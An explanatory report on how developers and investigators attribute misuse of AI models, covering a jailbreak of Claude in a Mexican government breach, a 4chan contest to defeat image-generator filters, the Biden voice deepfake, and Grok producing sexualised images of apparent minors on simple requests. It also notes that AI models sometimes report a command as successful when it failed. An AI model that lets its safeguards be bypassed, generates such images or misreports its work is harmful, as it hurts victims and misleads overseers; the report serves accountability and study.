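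An agency's failure to find a breach is weak evidence unless the search was thorough, and the same is true of a developer's failure to find that its model was involved. In the transcript Gambit supplied, the intruder wanted to erase traces of the activity, so an honest search could have missed the breach. The agencies also had reputations to protect. But Gambit's evidence came from the intruder's own files, and AI models wrote many of them. Models sometimes report success when a command has failed, so a file describing a theft is weaker evidence than the stolen records.

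A third possibility is that data left the agencies by another route. Valverde reports that Mexico's anticorruption ministry was investigating whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their credentials. According to a headline in IT Masters Mag's *Noticias sobre Gobierno*, the ministry had opened inquiries into alleged leaks at 20 agencies by 31 December 2025, almost two months before Gambit's report. It is unclear whether those leaks were part of the same campaign. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) covers a separate allegation that 120,000 digital tax receipts were on sale online, so the tax authority's denial of that breach does not address Gambit's claims.

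### How much a second investigator added

The best outside check on the harm comes from Dragos, which Gambit asked to study the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly scripts written by AI, and concluded that the intruder had significantly compromised the utility's office network. It found no evidence that the intruder had breached the systems that control the water supply. Dragos sells protection for such systems, so it might have benefited from a more alarming conclusion.

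Dragos was still relying on material supplied by Gambit, its analyst Jay Deen told Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Its report is therefore a second opinion on the same evidence, and it covers only one of the nine victims. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that, according to Gambit, the intruder broke into several of the organisations manually, so proof of a theft at one agency would not show that Claude had helped to break into it.

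The developers and agencies could learn more by comparing records. Anthropic knows when Claude issued its commands, and an agency may know when someone connected to its servers. If the times and commands matched, that would confirm an attack on the real network. Gambit could test the claim of theft by privately giving each agency a small sample of the records to compare with its own database. A match would show that the data had got out, though perhaps in an earlier leak. Valverde notes that a leak in September 2025 had already affected nearly 20 million pensioners.

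Until someone makes those comparisons, the findings should stay separate. Anthropic has confirmed the use of Claude and identified the accounts, but the person behind them is unknown. The evidence of a breach is fairly good for the water utility but still disputed for the agencies that deny one. The amount of data taken is also disputed.

Public databases do not always distinguish the confirmed misuse from the disputed theft. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states the theft as fact. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Mexican voters* page says that someone "reportedly" jailbroke Claude and that Claude "allegedly" helped in the theft. This wording fits the evidence on the theft better, but it is too cautious about the use of Claude, which Anthropic has confirmed.

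The developers could ban the accounts without resolving the dispute over the theft, because attempting the attack already broke their rules. But the bans may not have stopped the intruder. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links the campaign that Gambit described to activity in June 2026. If the same people were behind both, they continued for months after losing their accounts.

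### PromptLock: real software, no attack

A report can be right that AI was used and still describe an attack that never happened. In August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock used a freely available language model to write malicious code while it ran. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis.

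The samples came from New York University's engineering school, where doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built the software to demonstrate what language models could do in an attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They had uploaded it during routine testing without clearly marking its academic origin, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, and it did not work outside the laboratory.

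iTnews says that ESET had taken the files for working ransomware made by criminals. This overstates the mistake, since ESET's release of 27 August already called PromptLock a proof of concept. But the release also described it as a new type of ransomware "using GenAI to execute attacks", and a reader could easily have assumed that there were victims. ESET added a correction to its research post on 3 September, after the academics got in touch. It still calls the samples the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible as a description of the software.

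PromptLock ran the language model locally, so the model's developer could not have resolved this from its account logs. The developer would have done better to ask ESET whether anyone had been attacked. The same question is worth asking about any report that consists only of a malicious file.

The Mexican case is unlikely to be a misunderstood experiment like PromptLock. PromptLock's makers identified themselves within days, and no victim's network was involved. In Mexico, Dragos found signs of a long intrusion into a real utility, during which the intruder adapted their tools to what worked there.

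### The same demand for evidence, made of Anthropic

Developers also publish findings that outsiders cannot check. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic described what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. It said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It also said the group had used Claude against about 30 targets worldwide and succeeded against a few.

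The Stack collected the objections. A security consultant posting as Kostas T complained that Anthropic had not given defenders any indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as a web address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that organisations can look for in their own systems. Another specialist, djnn, asked which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and who was at risk. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta, which develops openly released models, also had an interest in that argument. The request for indicators is reasonable regardless of anyone's motives.

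But indicators would have resolved only some of the doubts. A bank that found a listed address in its records could suspect that the same attackers had visited it, but could not tell whether they had used Claude. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 by the security firm Volexity, which published indicators for a group it believed was using language models. Volexity had to infer AI use from the attackers' nonsensical decisions, their pace and the variety of their campaigns, and admitted that no single clue was conclusive. Anthropic had direct evidence of the AI use in its logs, but readers had to take its word for both the AI use and the attacks.

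Anthropic has since published more information that others can check. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report names malware and some of the suspects' online aliases, and its case study of a Russian espionage operation has a heading for indicators of compromise. Anthropic describes its attribution in that case as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It also cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on one of the group's techniques, so readers can compare accounts from two companies with different records.

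Anthropic says it published because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services and hopes to help other developers recognise similar activity. It also shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Private sharing can protect victims sooner than a public report, but the public can't tell what the partners received or whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions.

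The September report largely answers the complaint about indicators. Outsiders will find it harder to check Anthropic's claims about "uplift", its term for how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have without it. They would need the logs to see what Claude did, and even the logs would not show what the attackers could have managed without AI.

### What a developer should publish

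To make its findings checkable, a developer does not have to release whole conversations. A useful public report would contain:

- the models, products and dates involved, and the kind of evidence behind each finding
- how many of the suspect requests the models refused and how many they answered
- how many targets the attackers tried to reach, how many they breached, and how many victims confirmed it
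- indicators of compromise, with the dates on which each was in use
- a separate level of confidence for the model, the account, the people behind it and the harm.

The dates on which the attackers used each network address matter because hosting companies reassign addresses, and without the dates an organisation might accuse an innocent customer who received the same address later. Publishing indicators warns the attackers, so a developer may need to wait until it has cut off their access and told the victims. It should withhold the requests that defeated its safeguards, any working attack code and the victims' personal data. Victims and national response teams can receive more detail in private, including the entries that concern their own systems.

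Claims that rest on account logs need an outside reviewer who can read those logs. The reviewer should be free to choose which entries to examine, since the developer could otherwise show only the ones that support its version of events. At the start of the inquiry, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the preserved logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. This would let the reviewer detect later edits, but it would not prove that the logs were complete.

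Anthropic could help clarify the Mexican breach by disclosing how many of the nine agencies appear in the banned accounts' logs and whether any command returned what looked like government records. OpenAI could disclose how many of the intruder's requests its models answered. Neither company would have to reveal anything that would help another attacker.

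## Two deepfakes of January 2024: one traced to a developer, one never traced

Gambit had the text of the intruder's conversations with Claude, so Anthropic could search its logs for the same words. When two deepfakes spread in the United States in January 2024, investigators had only the finished recording and pictures. Within a week they linked the recording, an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, to a voice generator made by ElevenLabs. Nobody has publicly established which model made the pictures, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, but Microsoft changed its image generator because of them.

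### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded message) in which a voice like Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, counts 9,581 calls.

Pindrop, a company that sells software for detecting fake voices, published its analysis four days later in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, written by its chief executive (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). Pindrop removed silence and noise from the 39-second clip, reduced it to telephone quality and cut it into 155 quarter-second segments. Its software scored each segment for signs of synthetic speech. Pindrop then turned the traces left by the voice generator into a numerical "fakeprint" and compared this with the traces of 122 text-to-speech systems.

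The comparison gave a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components", so another company's product built from similar parts could have produced it. If the system that produced a voice is missing from the collection, this kind of comparison can also wrongly match the voice to the most similar system in it.

Pindrop checked its answer with ElevenLabs' own public detector, which gave an 84% probability that ElevenLabs had made the audio. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*, report that this score was for Pindrop's cleaned copy, and that journalists who tested a copy from the state attorney general's office got 2%. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, tested the attorney general's copy again in March for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The detector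 again gave 2%, rating it "very unlikely" that ElevenLabs had made the audio. Another free tool, AI or Not, rated the voice "likely human", and a third, from the University at Buffalo, gave a 69.7% likelihood of AI.

Both copies contained the same message, so the difference probably came from the condition of the audio. When ElevenLabs launched the detector in 2023, it said the tool was more than 99% accurate on unmodified audio and more than 90% accurate on audio that had been compressed or had echo added. It warned that accuracy would fall with further processing, and a recording of a phone call has usually gone through several such steps. The 84% figure also calls for some caution, because Pindrop prepared that copy and had a commercial interest in a clear answer. But Siwei Lyu, who researches media forensics at Buffalo, ran a copy through the detector himself and also concluded that ElevenLabs'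 software had probably made it.

### What the account logs could settle

Even a perfect detector would have shown only that the voice came from ElevenLabs, so finding the customer required the company's records. According to an unnamed source quoted by Murphy and colleagues, ElevenLabs investigated after hearing of Pindrop's findings, traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account. The company declined to discuss the incident at the time but later said it had deactivated the account, according to Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah in *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center*.

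In February, Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans, came forward as the creator of the audio and said that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him $150 for it. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) reports that Carpenter shared what he said was the original file and showed that ElevenLabs had closed his account, citing "unusual activity". ElevenLabs had therefore acted about four weeks before he spoke publicly.

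ElevenLabs has not explained how it found the account. Text-to-speech software works from typed words, and a bad phone line does not change those words. The company could therefore have searched its logs for a distinctive sentence from the robocall, even if its detector failed on the audio.

The timing of a match would also matter. E-mails in the FCC's order show that Kramer sent Carpenter the script at 8:57 on the morning of 20 January and received two versions of the audio at 10:13. A request made in those 76 minutes that contained the script would be very strong evidence, because no voter had yet heard the message. A match from 22 January might only show that someone had read the news.

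The logs were also limited because they led to Carpenter, who said he had made the audio but not distributed it. The FCC found Kramer by tracing the phone calls back through three companies. It fined him $6 million for faking the caller's number, an offence that does not depend on how he obtained the voice. The FCC also found that Carpenter had used ElevenLabs, citing Pindrop and NBC News rather than ElevenLabs' records. The public evidence is strong enough to treat the originating model as confirmed, although the log entries that would show this most directly remain private.

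### The Taylor Swift images

The Swift images went viral on X in the same week as the robocall. According to Gizmodo, at least one stayed online for 17 hours and drew 45 million views before X banned the account that posted it.

The technology news site 404 Media had seen the same pictures in a Telegram group a day earlier. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes 404 Media's finding that at least one tool the group used was a free Microsoft image generator. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* identifies the generator as Microsoft Designer. The reporting connects the pictures to the group and the group to Designer, but the group may also have used other generators.

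Other clues did not help identify the generator. OODA Loop's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge* summarises research by Graphika, a company that studies social networks, which traced the pictures to a contest on the forum 4chan to defeat the filters of several generators, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. The pictures had a visible watermark, but NBC New York reports that it belonged to a website known for publishing fake nudes, so it could show where someone had posted the pictures but not which model had made them. The pictures also came without a visible request, unlike many of the later sexual images made with Grok, which users asked for in public posts.

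Microsoft said it had been unable to reproduce such images. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, it added that its explicit-content filters had been running and that it had found no evidence "so far" that anyone had bypassed them. Designer could still have made the pictures, because Microsoft's testers may not have tried the wording that worked, and a filter that wrongly passes a picture may leave no record of the failure. Comparing the pictures with Designer's stored outputs would have been a better test, if Microsoft had kept them, but the statement does not mention such a comparison.

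DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reports Microsoft's position as "unable to confirm", which leaves the source of the images undetermined. No later public evidence has changed that.

### Fixing the tool without settling the attribution

Microsoft nevertheless strengthened Designer's filters on text requests "out of an abundance of caution". Thurrott reports that 404 Media then checked the loopholes people had reportedly been using and found they no longer worked.

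Microsoft could tighten Designer's filter without knowing who had made the Swift pictures. 404 Media had also alleged that people were using Designer to produce sexual images of celebrities, which gave Microsoft enough reason to act. Blocking more of these requests would do little harm to legitimate users, and Microsoft could relax the filter if it blocked too much. Banning someone for making the Swift pictures would have required evidence about a particular account. The amount of evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on the action it is considering.

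One objection is that people will take a fix as a confession, as happened to Microsoft. DT Next's headline calls Designer the tool that "created" the deepfakes, although its article reports that Microsoft could not confirm this, and 404 Media's headline makes the same claim. A developer worried about lawsuits might delay a useful fix to avoid such headlines. It can reduce this risk by announcing the fix together with what it knows about whether its tool was used, as Microsoft did, but it can't control how others summarise the announcement.

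Microsoft had also received a warning before the pictures spread. Shane Jones, an engineering lead at the company, believed he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Designer was partly based on. According to GeekWire, he reported it through Microsoft's internal security system on 1 December 2023. The security team replied the same day that the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, suggested he tell OpenAI, and closed the case.

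Jones says he wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and received no answer. Five days later he published a LinkedIn post urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He deleted it after his manager told him Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. On 30 January, after the Swift images had spread, he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general.

Microsoft and OpenAI replied that they had investigated and that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety filters. OpenAI said it investigated as soon as it received the report. This is compatible with Jones's account if OpenAI never told him about the investigation, or if it meant the copy of his report that a Microsoft manager later passed on. Jones said on the evening of 30 January that Microsoft had still not contacted him to discuss his concerns.

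The companies may have been right about Jones's technique, and nobody has shown that the makers of the Swift images used it. But their answer addressed only that technique, not whether Designer's filters were sound. 404 Media's check suggests that other methods had worked until Microsoft changed the tool. Neowin reports that Jones later supplied more evidence of weak safeguards and that Microsoft blocked further requests.

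The first reply to Jones was a triage failure whether or not his technique worked. The security team assessed his report as a threat to Microsoft's own systems, although he was warning about harm to other people, and then left him to contact the other company involved. A developer that builds on someone else's model should pass such a report on itself, with the reporter's permission, and keep its own case open until it has tested its product.

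### What one detector result is worth

The ElevenLabs scores conflict, so it is unclear how much a single result should change a developer's mind. The earlier formula for a failed watermark check assumed that the check never gives a false hit. Real detectors sometimes do, so the following calculation, which uses invented numbers, allows for false hits.

Suppose that, before any test, a suspect file has a 30% chance of having come from the developer's model. The developer's detector flags 90% of the model's own output and 2% of other files. Out of 1,000 such files, 300 would come from the model. The detector would flag 270 of those and 14 of the other 700, so 95% of the 284 flagged files would be the model's. Of the 716 unflagged files, 30, or 4%, would still come from the model.

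If the detector flagged only 40% of the model's files after recompression, down from 90%, and false alarms stayed at 2%, it would miss 180 of the 300 files.

| Copy tested | Chance after a positive | Chance after a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Good copy, 90% flagged | 95% | 4% |
| Recompressed copy, 40% flagged | 90% | 21% |

Recompression makes a negative result much less informative but has little effect on the value of a positive one. A negative result from a good copy cuts the chance to about a seventh of its starting value. From a recompressed copy, it only lowers the chance from 30% to 21%, so the developer would have little reason to drop the inquiry.

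ElevenLabs' detector reported a 2% probability that the company's software had made the robocall clip. Such a score is a reliable probability only for the kinds of audio on which the detector's maker has checked it. On a poor phone recording, a low score may mean only that the detector failed to detect signs of the software.

### How well watermarks and metadata work now

The best current evidence on watermarks comes from Google DeepMind's SynthID. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report that Google had put the watermark into more than ten billion images and video frames. They tested how reliably SynthID-O, a version offered to partners, and other watermarks could be detected after a wide range of ordinary edits. They set every detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, and SynthID-O missed the fewest marked ones.

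The company tested its own product, and a detector that withstands everyday changes may not withstand deliberate attack. But the low false-hit rate makes a positive result strong evidence. In the invented example, if the detector still caught only 40% of the model's files but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other files, a positive result would raise the chance that the file came from the model from 30% to over 99%. A negative result would remain about as weak as before.

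A SynthID mark no longer shows that a file came from Google, because OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for supported audio in July. An investigator therefore needs to know whose SynthID mark a file contains. OpenAI's checking tool can identify the mark in OpenAI's own files.

The most useful recent test of what survives sharing is *Drowning in AI Slop*, a September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of their origin. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, waited 24 hours and recorded which posts the platforms had labelled as AI-generated.

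| Platform | Files labelled as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 36 of 59 |

When the researchers downloaded the posts again, most of the original signals were gone. The ones left were those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read. This suggests that watermarks survive uploading better than metadata does, although the audit used only one or two files per tool and the researchers could not download every post. Someone like the daughter in the invented report can learn very little about where a picture came from if a social media post has no label.

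EU law may make the signals more common. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had four more months to comply, so the requirement has applied to all systems for only days, and the September audit shows little about its effect.

Signed metadata, where it survives, can be more reliable than a watermark. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* argues that such metadata gives no false positives, but this holds only while the signing keys are safe. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that C2PA metadata concerns a file's history, not the truth of what the file shows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls C2PA records evidence when present and "silent when absent", partly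 because attaching them is voluntary.

### How well detectors work now

Detectors do much worse on pictures from real disputes than on standard tests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors and AI models in *WildAIGC-Bench*. They used 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, mostly alongside news and public claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers included an AI image only if a source documented how someone had made or altered it.

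The table gives their results and applies them to the 30% starting chance from the invented example. Here the 30% is the chance that AI was involved at all, because none of these tests can identify which model was used.

| Type of system | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Chance after a positive | Chance after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% | 51% | 26% |
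| Language models specialised in forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% | 48% | 24% |
| General-purpose AI models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% | 80% | 18% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 94% | 15% |

A result from the average visual detector would barely help. With real and AI images weighted equally, one of these detectors averaged 95% accuracy on eight earlier collections but only 61% on this one. A vendor's accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the name of the test.

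The general-purpose models did better partly because they used clues outside the picture. When the researchers cropped away captions and visible marks, these models caught fewer fakes, while most visual detectors caught slightly more. Yu and colleagues also warn that models may have seen some of the images before. A private picture sent to one victim would have no caption or news coverage, so the 60% figure may be too optimistic for such a case.

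Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original photograph and rejected the edited one. For 17 of the 20 edited images that the researchers could pair with an original, most systems accepted both versions as real.

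Detectors can also be less accurate on images from new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested 12 detectors on images from 33 generators. One existing detector, B-Free, was 98.9% accurate on the old generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 72.1% accurate on GPT-Image-2. Across all 12, accuracy on GPT-Image-2 ranged from 49% to 76%. A developer can retrain a detector on images from its own new model before release, which outsiders cannot do.

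Audio detectors have improved since the robocall, at least on benchmarks. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's detector, cites an October leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95%. But compression still makes detectors less reliable. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applied seven AI-based compression methods to three collections of test recordings. These methods sharply reduced the performance of even otherwise robust detectors, while ordinary formats such as MP3 reduced it moderately. A developer or journalist using ElevenLabs' public detector, which is still available, should therefore look for the earliest and cleanest copy of a recording.

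Researchers have also worked on Pindrop's harder task of naming the system behind a voice. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports 99.76% accuracy on a benchmark at identifying which of several known systems produced a clip. The method can also leave a voice unattributed if it appears to come from an unknown system. When set to accept 95% of clips from known systems, it wrongly accepts about 2% of clips from unknown ones. That ability would matter in a case like the robocall, since Pindrop could name ElevenLabs only because it already had samples of ElevenLabs' voices.

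## Sexual images made with Grok: public evidence, private evidence and a developer's denial

Pindrop had to compare traces in a recording to link the Biden robocall to ElevenLabs. Nobody needed a detector for the sexual images that spread on X around New Year 2026, because Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted them from its own account. Later complaints concerned images that people had made in private or through another company's app, and these have been much harder to trace. (xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July.)

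### Requests that anyone could read

X users could tag @grok under a photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the edited picture as a reply. X opened image generation to all its users in December 2025, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Anyone reading the thread could see the original photo, the request and the result, which confirmed that Grok had made the image and which account had asked for it, though not who was behind the account. This proof depended on the live post, because a screenshot of such an exchange is easy to fake. Once X deleted a post, outsiders had to rely on X's own records.

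The European nonprofit AI Forensics published the first large count on 5 January. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covers 20,000 images that Grok generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, collected without filtering by content. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite estimated whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

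About 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. In 2% of the images, or about 400, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes this group as "appearing under 18" rather than 18 or younger, and adds that they were not necessarily in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked the group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes.

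The sample is good evidence that Grok produced such images, because a few clear examples are enough to show that, but it is weaker evidence of how many there were. Bouchaud calls the collection "not exhaustive" and does not say it was drawn at random, so multiplying the 2% by Grok's total output would not give a reliable total. Gemini estimated age from appearance, and the manual search covered only the people it had classified as young, so it would have missed any girl Gemini classified as an adult. The collection also excluded private images and any posts that X had deleted before 2 January.

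The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated the total from a different sample of 20,000 images, drawn at random from about 4.6 million that Grok generated between 29 December and 8 January. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the CCDH estimated there were 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

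The figure of 23,000 is 0.5% of the total, or only about 100 images in the sample. With so few, chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,500 and 27,500, even if CCDH made no mistakes about age. The analysis was also AI-assisted, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH's share is more than three times Bouchaud's 30 in 20,000, but the two groups used different definitions and their dates only partly overlap.

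### "Literally zero"

On 14 January, Musk wrote on X that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero", as quoted in Firstpost's *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026). Bouchaud's 30 images do not directly contradict this, because the people in them mostly wore bikinis or transparent clothes and Musk mentioned only naked images. He was also describing only what he knew. But a reader could easily have taken the post as a denial of what AI Forensics had found.

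Other evidence is harder to reconcile with "zero". Bouchaud reports that someone asked Grok for a sexually explicit picture under what appears to be a teenager's post, and that Grok complied. On 7 January, WIRED reported on a researcher's review of 800 archived links to images and videos made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which cites the article, slightly under 10% appeared to include child sexual abuse material. The archived links were not a random sample, and the researcher judged age by eye. Still, this was a public report, published a week before Musk's post, of the kind of image he said he knew nothing about.

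Grok had generated an apology on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. The apology is poor evidence of what the company knew, because a chatbot can generate one without any employee having looked at the images.

Musk also argued that Grok refuses illegal requests and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. But AI Forensics found that Grok had fulfilled simple, direct requests from users on X.

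In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the first case of its kind. Police arrested the man in February, so the suit does not show what Musk knew in January.

xAI held Grok's logs and its sister company held the public posts, but Musk did not mention how many images staff had reviewed, or whether they had looked beyond X.

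### Private images and the evidence in the lawsuits

Grok's website keeps images private by default, so the people in them usually find out from someone else. In a proposed class action that began on 23 January, three of the four plaintiffs saw pictures of themselves on X that Grok had altered. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user. According to KQED, she learned on 26 February that police had arrested her father on charges related to child sexual abuse material, and she alleges that he had used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor.

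xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas, to pause it during related criminal proceedings and to make the plaintiffs give their names. These requests concern procedure, not whether Grok made the images. The judge let the plaintiffs stay pseudonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. He later refused to pause or move the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

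xAI used a similar argument against Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk. She sued in New York over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made of her, including one showing her as a child. Baldocchi (2026), in *Defective by Design*, reports that xAI sought to move her case to federal court and sued her in Texas for breaking X's user agreement.

The attribution is most uncertain in a class action that three Tennessee teenagers filed on 16 March. In December 2025, an anonymous Instagram user warned one of them that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her. Police arrested the acquaintance later that month and searched his phone. The complaint alleges that police told another girl's mother that he had made the images with xAI's tool, which he reached through an app on the phone.

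The plaintiffs did not name the app. They alleged "on information and belief", meaning that they believed it but could not yet prove it, that the app's maker had bought access to Grok and that xAI's own servers had produced the images. Two details in the complaint give less support than they seem to:

- **The API.** The complaint cites xAI's launch of an interface through which other companies could use Grok Imagine. That launch was on 28 January 2026, a month after the arrest. xAI may have had an earlier arrangement with the app, but the complaint does not identify one.
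- **The dates.** The complaint says that the images of two of the girls could have been made from 28 July 2025, the day xAI released Grok Imagine. This starting date assumes that Grok made them, so it cannot also be evidence that Grok did.

In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, the developer of the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They now allege that the app relied on Stability AI's tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The public evidence does not establish which model produced the images, and because an app can offer several models, both companies' models could have been involved. If the app ran only Stable Diffusion, xAI would find no record of the requests in its logs, and Stability AI probably has no logs of them either.

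A watermark might have helped, but the complaint says that nothing labelled the images as AI-generated. Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that in March xAI had not adopted the kind of watermark Google and OpenAI use. The most direct check would be to ask the app's maker which model it called on the relevant dates. Stability AI told reporters that it had "robust safeguards", which does not show whether the app used its model.

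The July complaint also added two plaintiffs whose link to Grok appears stronger. Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of her at age 11. The evidence includes a tip that xAI allegedly sent to the authorities about his requests. Jane Doe 5 alleges that a classmate's adult relative used Grok on her eighth-grade graduation photo. Police arrested and charged him, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* (2026).

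Three later private suits rely on different kinds of evidence. An Arkansas family's suit arises from a criminal case against a photographer, according to Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents the family. In August, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had made new images from decades-old pictures of her (The Star, *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*, 2026). Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* reports that she also accuses xAI of including images of her abuse in its datasets. To test that claim, an investigator would need xAI's training data as well as Grok's logs. The writer Amani Al-Khatahtbeh sued in November over images that Grok had allegedly posted under her photo on X, some with her hijab removed.

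Three states have also sued, Oregon and Virginia on 23 November and New Mexico on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants, but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release does not date the warnings. Warnings from before December could show that xAI knew of the risk before the images spread on X.

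| Suit (2026) | Alleged link to Grok | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| St. Clair, January | Images Grok made of her on X | Competing cases in New York and Texas, early 2026 |
| Four pseudonymous plaintiffs, January | Public replies for three, a father's arrest for one | Judge refused to pause or move it, September |
| Five Jane Does, March | Criminal investigations, and xAI's own tip for one | Amended complaint, July |
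| Arkansas family, July | Criminal case against a photographer | Complaint filed |
| Survivor of earlier abuse, August | New images made from old pictures of her | Complaint filed |
| Al-Khatahtbeh, November | Public replies under her photo | Complaint filed |
| Oregon and Virginia, November | CCDH's sample and later tests of Grok | Complaints filed |
| New Mexico, December | Dozens of images of residents | Complaint filed |

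In reply to the Oregon and Virginia suits, the company said that people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get round its safeguards. It also acknowledged that some had "found ways to misuse Grok Imagine" earlier in the year, but an individual plaintiff cannot tell from this whether Grok made the images of her.

### The duty to report to NCMEC

US online services must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider must report as soon as reasonably possible once it has actual knowledge of facts or circumstances that indicate an apparent offence. It does not need proof that the offence took place, and it has no duty under this section to search for offences.

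A vague accusation from a stranger probably does not give a developer actual knowledge. A report that includes a link or an account name may lead to that knowledge, because staff can open the link or account and see what is there. A developer that receives such a report should therefore check it promptly, even if the reporter is anonymous.

The law lets providers decide most of what a report contains, so a provider can meet its legal duty with a report that police cannot use. Providers can choose, for example, whether to attach the images or give the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. In a March 2026 report, NCMEC wrote that many providers leave out the information investigators need because the law does not require it.

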